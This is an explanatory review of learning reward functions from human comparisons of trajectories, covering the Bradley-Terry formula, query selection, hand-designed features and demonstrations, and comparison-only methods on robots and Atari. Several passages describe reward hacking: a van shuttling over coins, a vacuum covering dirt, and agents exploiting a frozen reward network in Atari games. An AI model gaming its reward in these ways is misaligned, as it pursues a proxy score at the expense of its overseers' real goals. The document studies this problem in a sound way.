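# Learning reward functions from human comparisons of trajectories, and how much the learner must know about the task beforehand

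## How a reward is fitted to comparisons

Learning a reward function from comparisons is a way to train a program on a task whose goal nobody has written down as a formula. A person watches two short recordings of the program's behaviour and says which is better. A second program uses many such answers to work out a rule for scoring behaviour, called the reward function, and the first program then trains to score as high as it can under that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the present form of the idea to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. People call the technique preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, two terms with overlapping meanings. The second is better known because developers of large language models use the technique.

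A choice between two recordings carries at most one bit of information, and specifying a task like walking or driving takes far more. So either the person must make a great many comparisons or the learner must already know something about the task. Researchers disagree about how much it should know and what kind of knowledge it should have, but they all fit rewards to comparisons in much the same way.

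### A van on a grid

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a small task that works well as an example. A delivery van moves on a ten-by-ten grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Entering a cell of white road gives a reward of −1, and entering a cell of brick gives −2. A coin in the cell adds 1 to that reward, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The run ends when the van reaches the destination, for a reward of 50, or hits a sheep, for a reward of −50.

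The program that drives the van is the agent. Its situation at each step, here the van's location, is the state. In many tasks the agent gets only an observation, such as a camera image, that shows part of the state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it may be partly random. The list of prices is the reward function, which gives every step a number. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards. If the van crosses two white cells and a brick one and then arrives, its return is −1 −1 −2 +50, or 46.

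Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy whose average return is as high as possible. Textbooks often define return with a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, but the van's task doesn't use one.

A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its partial return. The middle two moves of the run above, one white cell and one brick, form a segment with a partial return of −3. A segment shown to a person as a video is called a clip, and the person who compares clips is called the rater.

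### Why learn the reward

Knox and colleagues know the van's reward function because they made it up. Most tasks don't come with a reward function, and writing one is harder than it looks. For example, coins in the van's world do not disappear when the van drives over them. This does no harm when a coin is worth 1, because it can at best cancel the penalty for driving on the road. If a coin were worth 3, the van could shuttle between a coin and the white cell next to it, gaining 1 on every round trip. After a hundred moves, it would have as much reward as a delivery gives, without delivering anything.

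Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up. The survey also describes other problems. A reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these can conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment, should count as infinitely bad, but the standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer must pick an arbitrary finite one. When several aims compete, somebody has to decide how much each counts against the others, and may not know the right weights. According to the survey, designing a reward often takes "a lot of task-specific prior knowledge".

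The obvious alternative is to show the agent what to do. In behavioural cloning, the agent learns to copy a demonstrator's action in each state. Its main weakness, according to Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, is that small errors carry the agent into situations the demonstrations never covered, where the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations a reward function that would explain them. Kaufmann and colleagues list four difficulties with this method. Demonstrations do not in general determine the reward, good demonstrations must be available, the agent struggles to do better than its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Good demonstrations are especially hard to get for a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, an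 example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

Judging a task takes less skill than performing it. Zhang and colleagues compare the rater to a sports coach, who can tell a good attempt from a bad one but cannot perform at the athlete's level. The rater does not score every move directly, mainly because there is too much to watch. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano and colleagues point out, so a learned reward function scores the behavior the rater does not watch. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give one a numerical score.

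### The Bradley-Terry formula

To infer rewards from a rater's answers, a program needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how the answers depend on the rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. The model assigns each player a positive strength, and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of their strengths.

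For clips, the strength is *e* raised to the power of the partial return. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the summed rewards of clips A and B, which should be of equal length. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The probability that the rater prefers clip A to clip B is a logistic function of the difference between their summed rewards. If the sums are 3 for A and 2 for B, their strengths are e³ and e², or about 20.1 and 7.4, and the probability that the rater prefers A is 20.1 divided by 27.5, or 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so no number of comparisons can show whether a constant has been added to both sums. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Reward therefore has a unit, with one point being the difference at which the rater picks the better clip about three times in four.

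Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. An important practical difference is that a new chess player has no rating until he has played, while a function that gives the reward for each step can score clips that no rater has seen, because a clip's strength is the sum of its step rewards.

Hamilton and colleagues review one justification for the Bradley-Terry formula, due to the statistician I. J. Good, that starts from odds. Suppose the rater prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1. If odds multiply along the chain, so that the rater prefers A to C at 6 to 1, then the choices must follow the formula. Whether real raters' odds multiply this way is an empirical question. The main rival among statisticians, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one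 derived from the normal distribution, and the fitted results are usually very similar. The input to the curve is far more contentious. Knox and colleagues argue that partial return alone is not enough, because raters also respond to how promising the van's position is at the start and end of a clip.

### Which way an answer moves the rewards

A reward function learned from data is a reward model, and nowadays it is usually a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Fitting it means choosing weights under which the rater's actual answers come out as probable as possible. In practice programs minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

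$$-\big[\mu_A \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) + \mu_B \log P(B \text{ preferred to } A)\big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the rater chose A, and the reverse if the rater chose B. Both are one half if the rater called the clips equally good. Christiano and colleagues discard a pair when the rater cannot compare the clips. The program adds up the losses over all the answers. The loss is larger when the rater picks the clip with the lower summed reward. For example, if the summed rewards are 3 for A and 2 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

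A half-trained reward model for the van might wrongly score brick cells above white ones, giving 1.5 for a brick cell and 1 for a white one. Clip A shows the van crossing two brick cells, and clip B shows it crossing two white cells, so their rewards sum to 3 and 2. The model therefore predicts a 73% chance that the rater will prefer A, but the rater picks B.

The slope of the loss with respect to each clip's sum is the predicted chance that the rater prefers that clip, minus 1 if the rater chose it or 0 if not. This gives 0.73 − 0 = 0.73 for A and 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for B. Training moves against the slope, so A's sum should fall and B's should rise by equal amounts. Each clip has two cells of one kind, so the slope for a cell's value is twice as large, about 1.46 in size. With a step size of 0.1, brick drops from 1.5 to 1.35 and white road rises from 1 to 1.15, which raises the predicted chance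 that the rater prefers B from 27% to 40%. If the rater had picked A, as the model predicted, the same step size would have moved each value by only 0.05, in the opposite direction.

The learner cannot tell from one answer which moment in a clip decided it. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem. The formula spreads the correction evenly over the steps, so if clip A had contained one brick cell and one coin, both would have lost value, and the coin's loss would have been a mistake. Other comparisons have to correct such mistakes. When the same kind of cell appears equally often in both clips, the two corrections to it cancel. Over many varied pairs, the corrections therefore accumulate on whatever differs between the clips that raters like and the clips they don't.

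Suppose the rater compares the brick and white clips 100 times and picks the white one 88 times. The corrections balance when the model predicts 88%, which happens when the white clip's sum is 2 higher, the same gap as in the van's true rewards (−2 against −4). The size of a preference is therefore inferred from how inconsistently the rater chooses. If the rater always picked white, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the gap would grow without limit. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite strengths: for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other.

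The procedure is maximum likelihood for a binary logit, a standard model of choice in economics, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The procedure has changed little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same loss for language models, with a pair of written answers in place of the two clips. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the person with a vision-language model, a program that takes both images and text, to compare clips of a simulated robot arm. Bradley-Terry is one of the two formulas fitted to the model's labels. *RENEW* (2026) applies the formula to a learned simulation of the environment, to correct it where its predictions are unrealistic.

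Once it has a reward model, the program trains the agent on it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and usually collects more comparisons from the rater on the new behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model is fitted to predict answers about pairs of clips, but the agent uses it to decide what to do. A model that predicts the answers decently can still lead to a poor policy.

### Where prior knowledge enters

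Prior knowledge, in this setting, is whatever the designers build into a method before the rater's first answer. It can enter in three places.

One thing the learner may be given beforehand is the form of the reward function. If a designer tells the program that the van's reward is a weighted sum of brick cells, white cells, coins, roadblocks, sheep and deliveries, the program only has to find six weights. These quantities are called features, and many early methods relied on them. Wirth and colleagues observe that choosing features usually takes expert knowledge and shifts the problem to the user. With a neural network that works from the raw image of the map, the user doesn't have to choose features, but the network may need many more comparisons.

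Knowledge also comes from the environment and the data. Some methods that Wirth and colleagues survey need a correct model of how the environment responds to actions to plan ahead, and others need a simulator that can start from any state. Less obviously, the rules for ending a run can reveal the task, which is why Christiano and colleagues altered their simulated robot tasks. The choice of clips to show can also reveal it.

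The last place where task knowledge can enter is the assumed model of the rater. Bradley-Terry with partial returns assumes that raters add up the rewards in each clip and err most when the sums are close. Other assumptions require more knowledge of the task. One method in the survey by Wirth and colleagues assumes that the rater prefers whichever clip is closer to what an ideal policy would have done. Using this method requires defining "closer" for the task, which in many domains takes a lot of expertise.

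Knowledge about one particular task is task-specific, and a method or assumption that stays the same for every task is task-agnostic. These are matters of degree, and a fair test of any method is how much of it someone would have to change to give the agent a different task. The list of six features for the van is about as task-specific as knowledge gets, while the assumption that rewards add up over steps applies just as well to a walking robot. Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four observations for Atari video games, and on the current observation and action for robots. That choice falls in between, because it depends on the kind of input but not on which game the agent is playing.

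Researchers have taken four views of where knowledge of the task should come from. Some would write down the relevant features and collect demonstrations, so that little is left to learn from the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues relied, as far as they could, on the comparisons alone. Others would supplement the comparisons with general methods that aren't specific to one task. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) describes methods that let the agent explore before it has any goal, or that assume a rater's answer still holds when the clips are trimmed. And some would train a single reward model on many tasks, hoping that a description or a handful of comparisons will be enough for the next one.

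## The case for hand-designed features and demonstrations

The designer of a self-driving car knows before asking anyone that passengers care about speed, staying in lane and not hitting other cars, but not how much speed a particular passenger would give up for a wider gap to the next car. On this view, comparisons should settle only such trade-offs, and the designer should write down the rest. If the list of features is right, a few comparisons are enough to learn a short list of weights that a person can read and check.

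Write $\Phi_1(\xi), \dots, \Phi_d(\xi)$ for the totals of $d$ features over a trajectory $\xi$. The reward of the trajectory is a weighted sum,

$$R(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_d\Phi_d(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

and the weights are the only unknowns. The van's reward has this form, with six features.

Suppose two features describe a drive: the distance it covers and the gap it keeps to other cars, each on some convenient scale. If their weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, a drive with totals (3, 1) has reward $3w_1 + w_2$, and one with totals (2, 4) has reward $2w_1 + 4w_2$. If the passenger picks the (2, 4) drive and never makes mistakes, that drive must have the larger reward, so $w_1 < 3w_2$. If the passenger then picks (5, 2) over (3, 4), $w_1 > w_2$. The weight on distance therefore lies between one and three times the weight on the gap. Together, the two answers also imply that both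 weights are positive, so the program didn't need that information beforehand.

Only the ratio and signs of the two weights affect which drive is best, so a pair of weights can be treated as a direction. The first answer ruled out half of the 360 degrees of possible directions, and the second cut the remaining 180 to about 27.

Real passengers make mistakes, so most of these methods assign a probability to every candidate set of weights instead of ruling any out. In the first comparison, weights of (1, 1) give the drives scores of 4 and 6, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives an 88% chance that the passenger would choose as they did. Weights of (4, 1) give scores of 13 and 12, which lowers that chance to 27%. If the two candidates were equally plausible before the answer, (1, 1) is now about 3.3 times as plausible as (4, 1).

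### Choosing the next question

Many questions would waste the passenger's time. After the two answers above, the program would learn almost nothing from a comparison of (6, 1) with (2, 2), because (6, 1) wins under every pair of weights that is still possible. The passenger's choice between (4, 1) and (3, 3) would show whether $w_1$ is more than twice $w_2$, which cuts the range of ratios in half. Choosing questions for what their answers will reveal is called active learning.

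Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, chose questions by volume removal. The volume is the sum of the candidates' probabilities, before anyone rescales them to add up to 1. An answer multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer under that candidate, so the total shrinks. The program looks for the pair of trajectories that shrinks it most even if the less helpful answer comes back:

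$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B \mid w)]\big\}$$

Here $P(A \mid w)$ is the chance that a passenger with weights $w$ picks A. The average of $1-P(A \mid w)$ is the predicted chance of B, so the rule selects a question for which the program's prediction is as close as possible to fifty-fifty.

In the thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) proves that a program using this method, choosing one question at a time, removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy would, provided it may ask about three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling the weights and from searching for the best pair.

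A fifty-fifty prediction can also mean that the question is useless. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under volume removal. The search avoids such questions only when it happens to settle on another solution. Near-identical pairs are a more realistic problem. If a car is learning how fast to merge and the right speed is between 20 and 30 mph, comparing 24.9 with 25.1 mph splits the range in half, but no passenger can tell the two speeds apart.

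Their alternative is information gain, which subtracts the passenger's uncertainty from the program's:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose half of the candidate weights favour A and half favour B. If every candidate predicts the choice with certainty, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If each candidate gives its favourite an 88% chance, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. If the clips are identical, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Volume removal gives all three questions the same score.

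Bıyık and colleagues tested the rules on people. Fifteen compared clips from two simulators, one of driving and one of a robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 compared the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in shuffled order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulators, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

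Questions chosen for information gain can still be strange. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues show one in which a driver must choose between a car that keeps crashing into another vehicle and a car that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer provides some information about the weights on collisions and lane-keeping, but little about how anybody wants to be driven. Katz and colleagues instead showed pairs of drives that were each the best possible under some plausible set of weights.

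### How few answers were enough

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), one of the earliest methods, relied least on a designer. It was motivated by robot swarms, which are impractical to simulate accurately. A person can see whether a swarm is behaving well but cannot say what each robot should do. The method groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and uses the share of time the robot spends in each cluster as a feature. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but nobody has to specify them by hand.

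The person watches one complete run at a time and says whether it beats the best run so far. The program then looks for small weights that score each preferred run higher than its rival by a clear margin, instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the 2011 version of the method, the robot chose its next run by adding a bonus for novelty to its current estimate of quality. In the 2012 version, the program scores each candidate run and the best run so far under every set of weights that fits the answers, and keeps the higher of the two scores each time. The robot chooses the candidate for which these higher scores have the highest average, which the program approximates because computing it exactly would take too long. This favors runs that might turn out much better over runs that would only be informative.

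Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard simulated problems. In one, a car has to get up a hill, and in the other, a program sets the dose of a cancer drug to keep both the tumour and the side effects small. A fixed rule, not a person, made the comparisons. After about 15 of them, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration.

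That is impressive for 15 bits, but both problems have only two state variables, such as the car's position and speed. Clusters can cover such a small space without a designer's help, but covering every possible camera image would be much harder. Even here, no automatic feature represents the goal, because a run ends when the car reaches the top and so the top never appears in the description of the run. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds on average on this problem, against two on the cancer drug problem, and Akrour and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of expert features.

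In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) kept probabilities over policies and did not fit a reward. The task knowledge went instead into a measure of how far apart two states are and a simulator that can start both clips from the same chosen state. The distance measure is needed for the rater model described earlier, which is based on closeness to an ideal policy. The program looks for start states from which two plausible policies behave very differently, and shows the rater a clip of each policy. Simulated raters gave the answers here too.

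Sadigh and colleagues' method requires much more from the designer. Its driving reward has five hand-tuned features: distance from the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to another car. The penalty for nearing the edge of the road, for example, falls off exponentially with the square of the distance. The program also needs equations for how the cars move, because it generates its questions from scratch, including where the cars start and what the other car does.

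In simulation, with an ideal user whose true weights the researchers knew, this method of inventing questions beat both randomly chosen scenarios and a search through a fixed list of questions. Inventing questions helped only when they had to use drives a car could produce. When the program could ask about any combination of feature values, a fixed list worked just as well.

Sadigh then tried the method on people, who answered ten questions each. Ten is very few, but the program began with a reference distribution over the weights, which the answers only adjusted. People preferred the drive produced by their learned weights to drives produced by altered weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that ten answers could capture one person's taste. Sadigh suspected that the weights were similar because of the features and the simulator.

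### Demonstrations as a starting point

A demonstration can tell the program far more than the single bit in a comparison. Bıyık and colleagues combine the two by letting demonstrations set the starting probabilities and using comparisons to refine them. They assume that a person with weights $w$ produces a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$$

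Better trajectories are more likely to be demonstrated, and $\beta$ sets how much the learner trusts the demonstrator. When $\beta$ is zero, the demonstration has no effect, and when $\beta$ is large, it rules out most reward weights that would make it a poor choice.

In experiments with simulated users, one demonstration and ten comparisons were enough to learn reward weights that pointed in nearly the right direction. Without the demonstration, matching that result took 30 comparisons for a driving task, 35 for a spacecraft landing and 20 for a robot arm's reaching task, so one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.

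On the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, although still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to give on the arm, and several poor ones led the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which comparisons then had to correct.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, when the program chooses questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration provides the same amount of information either way, but the program can choose better questions if it already has the demonstration. In simulation, the advantage was consistent but small.

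Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person tried two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that combined a single demonstration with 15 comparisons. They judged that the combined system did the task better and said they would rather use it again. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The demonstration-only system often gave the obstacle too much weight, and in a new layout with the obstacle closer, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. People did not find the combined system any easier to use, perhaps because it took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

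Even skilled demonstrations can mislead the learner. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite an earlier driving study in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive the way they did, but actually preferred a more defensive one. A perfect recording of their driving would teach the wrong weights, and only a question about alternatives could reveal their actual preference.

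Demonstrations can also replace hand-designed features. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) fitted a neural network to game images, with no hand-designed features. The agent began by imitating human play. The demonstrations also supplied ready-made comparisons, because the researchers assumed that the human's clip was better than the agent's. The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, without using the game's own score for training.

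The learned reward was less reliable than those results suggest. Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward network and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the agent learned to exploit the network's mistakes, so the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. In the main experiments, new labels on the agent's latest behaviour could correct such mistakes. Demonstrations provide examples of good play, but few of the odd behaviour that an agent finds when it searches for reward.

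In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned a reward function from ranked demonstrations, none of which had to be good. They turned each pair of demonstrations into comparisons between short pieces of them, then fitted a reward network to these comparisons in the usual way. If the reward captures what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, an agent trained on it can improve beyond the best one. Their agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

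Bıyık and colleagues think the Atari approach still needs too much data to be practical for physical robots. They keep the weighted sum of features because it lets them learn from a single demonstration and about a dozen answers.

### When a feature is missing

All of this depends on having the right list of features. If a passenger hates sudden braking and no feature measures it, a smooth drive and a jerky one can have identical feature totals. The formula then predicts a 50% chance for each under any weights, so the program learns nothing no matter how often the passenger picks the smooth drive.

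The problem is worse when the missing feature is correlated with one on the list. If jerky drives in the questions are usually also fast, the program will infer that the passenger dislikes speed. More answers of the same kind will strengthen that inference, and the program will choose slow drives even where a fast one would be smooth.

There is good evidence that hand-designed features can leave little room for drivers to differ. Katz and colleagues asked 15 drivers 100 questions each, using four hand-designed features much like Sadigh's, and the drives that came out as best were almost identical for 14 of the 15. Sadigh had found similar weights after ten questions, but since the results were also similar after 100, too few answers cannot be the whole explanation.

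A feature can also be included in the wrong form. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm play a version of mini-golf with eight targets, which each user privately scored from 2 to 9. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also its two features. A weighted sum of speed and angle always increases in one direction, so it is highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot furthest to the right, and no weights can make a target in the middle the best one. The designer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but would then have to tell the robot where the targets are.

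They kept the features but replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Theirs assumes little more than that similar shots earn similar rewards, so the reward can peak anywhere. Ten users answered 15 questions for each method. The Gaussian process then predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, against 62% for the weighted sum. On a nine-point scale, users rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 and the weighted sum's best shot 3.4. Each user answered only five new questions, so the ratings are probably better evidence than the predictions.

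The Gaussian process's extra flexibility does little harm when it isn't needed. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. The method needs a short list of features because the computation becomes heavy as the list grows, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to design them. A Gaussian process given only speed and angle can learn how the reward depends on them, but not that the user also cares about noise.

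To get more information from each question, Basu and colleagues also asked which feature mattered most to the choice. Suppose the passenger compares drives of (3, 1) and (4, 4) and picks (4, 4). That drive scores higher on both features, so if both weights are positive, the program learns almost nothing from the choice. But the drives differ by 1 in ground covered and by 3 in the gap, so if the passenger names the gap as the reason, then probably $3w_2 > w_1$.

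In a driving task with seven features, ten people answered 20 comparison questions with reasons and 20 without. In new situations, they chose the drive learned with reasons over the one learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's comparisons were also more consistent when they had to give reasons. Basu and colleagues point out that their program had picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which may have made the comparisons easier. People can name a feature only if it is on the list and they understand what it means.

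*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes how a person can add a feature to the list by teaching it directly. When someone pushes a robot arm in a way that no feature on the list explains, the robot asks for help. The person then guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is high to one where it is low, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. Each position along the way should score lower than the one before, which gives the program many comparisons about that one feature. The program fits a small network to these comparisons and adds the network's output to the list. This answers the objection, but it requires a person who knows what is missing and can demonstrate it in isolation.

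Sadigh's thesis has the more modest aim of measuring how wrong the learned reward might be. If the learned reward puts drive B ahead by 2 points and the person picks A, the errors in the two scores must differ by more than 2. Sadigh uses many such answers to get a distribution of errors, and takes a bound $\delta$ from it. The thesis uses this bound to test a self-driving car against human drivers whose rewards have been learned imperfectly. The test looks for the most dangerous action a driver might take among those whose learned reward is within $2\delta$ of the best. The method assumes that people answer without mistakes, so it counts any mistakes they do make as errors in the reward. This may overstate the reward's error, which is safer here than understating it.

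Katz and colleagues went furthest towards learning the features. They kept their four hand-designed features and added a fifth, computed by a small neural network trained on the same comparisons. Predictions on 75 new questions improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features had predicted best. The best drives also began to differ from person to person, as one would hope.

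The improvement required 100 answers from each person, 70 for training the networks and 30 for choosing among them. The fifth feature, which mixed heading, speed and distance from the other car, was also hard to interpret. Katz and colleagues could do so only by plotting its value while holding most of its inputs fixed. They had kept the four original features partly so that some of the reward would stay interpretable.

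Even the network depended on the designer's choice of inputs. These included the distance to the other car but not which car was ahead, so the network could not distinguish leading from following. When Katz and colleagues added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the network for one driver gave clearly higher rewards for being in front. They thought that a reward made only of learned features might also perform well but warned that it could need too much data, though Christiano and colleagues had already trained such a reward in 2017.

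## The case for learning from comparisons alone

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can neither demonstrate it nor describe it in features. One of their examples is a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. But a person can still tell which of two attempts is better. On this view, a neural network should learn the reward from such judgments, with the agent's observations as input.

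They also wanted people without technical training to do the teaching, in a few hours at most. This is harder with a neural network than with a short list of weights, because a network has far more parameters to fit. Their experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's method had, but took less than ten times as much human time because people compared clips of one or two seconds instead of complete runs.

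### Three processes at once

The program runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a rater. The third refits the reward model to the rater's answers.

These processes run at the same time, so the agent trains on a reward that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly in small steps, because these had worked before with changing rewards. For the robots, they also added a bonus for varied actions so that the agent would not stop exploring too early.

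The rater sees two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and an Atari clip lasts 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer.

The reward model for the robots is a network with two layers of 64 units that takes the robot's measurements and actions as input. For Atari, a larger network takes the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The program fits both networks using the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, plus several additions that had helped in early experiments.

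One addition is an ensemble of three networks in place of a single one. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, with some repeated and others left out. The program rescales each network's rewards and averages them. It holds back about 37% of the answers from each network as a check. A penalty on large weights discourages memorising, and the program adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

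Another addition deals with slips. Raters sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry formula treats such a mistake as nearly impossible, so a single slip can pull the rewards hard in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. If $P$ is the formula's probability that the rater prefers clip A, the program uses

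$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Suppose A's summed reward is 5 higher than B's and the rater picks B. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of 0.7% and a loss of 5.0, while the adjusted formula gives it a probability of 5.6% and a loss of 2.9. The slope of the loss, which determines how far the answer moves the rewards, drops from 0.99 to 0.11. The drawback is that the adjustment reduces the effect of a correct answer just as much when the reward model is confidently wrong.

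Before the agent trains on the learned reward, the program shifts the reward to an average of zero and rescales it to a fixed spread. The shift doesn't change how well the reward fits the comparisons, because a constant added to every step cancels out when two clips of equal length are compared.

To choose questions, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, computes each network's prediction for each pair, and shows the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If the three networks give clip A chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, the answer will count against at least one of them. If all three give 50%, the clips may be equally good, and the program skips the pair. Volume removal, the older rule, would score both pairs the same. However, the three networks can make the same prediction because they share a mistake, which this method would never find.

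The timing of the comparisons also matters. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 for each Atari game, show an untrained agent. After that, comparisons become less and less frequent. This schedule gives the reward model a reasonable start and leaves some comparisons for judging what the agent does later.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure results and to produce synthetic labels, which are error-free comparisons computed from that reward. Contractors given short written instructions for each task made most of the human comparisons.

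On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward guides the agent better because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to a high reward soon afterwards.

On most tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels worked much better than synthetic ones. Raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

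These human results are weak evidence. Each comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average five runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight tasks. The robot tasks were also easy for a reward model. Their true rewards are second-degree polynomials in the robot's measurements, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model could have learned them. They used a neural network so that the same method would work for more complicated rewards.

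Later results with human labels are less encouraging. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used the same basic loss and about 5,700 comparisons from each rater to train reward networks for Hopper, a one-legged robot that was also among the 2017 tasks. Agents trained on these rewards reached an average return of 991, against 2,540 with the true reward. Unlike the 2017 comparisons, these were derived from numerical ratings and came from a fixed collection, so no rater could respond to what the new agents did.

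Atari was harder than the robot tasks. People provided 5,500 labels for each game, which took about five hours. With only 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*. On *Seaquest* and *Qbert* they came close more slowly. On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a great deal but never matched it.

Human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the contractors made mistakes, judged the same run differently from one another, and worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a few kinds of situation.

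With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, an account for DeepMind, that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming *Qbert* and *Breakout*.

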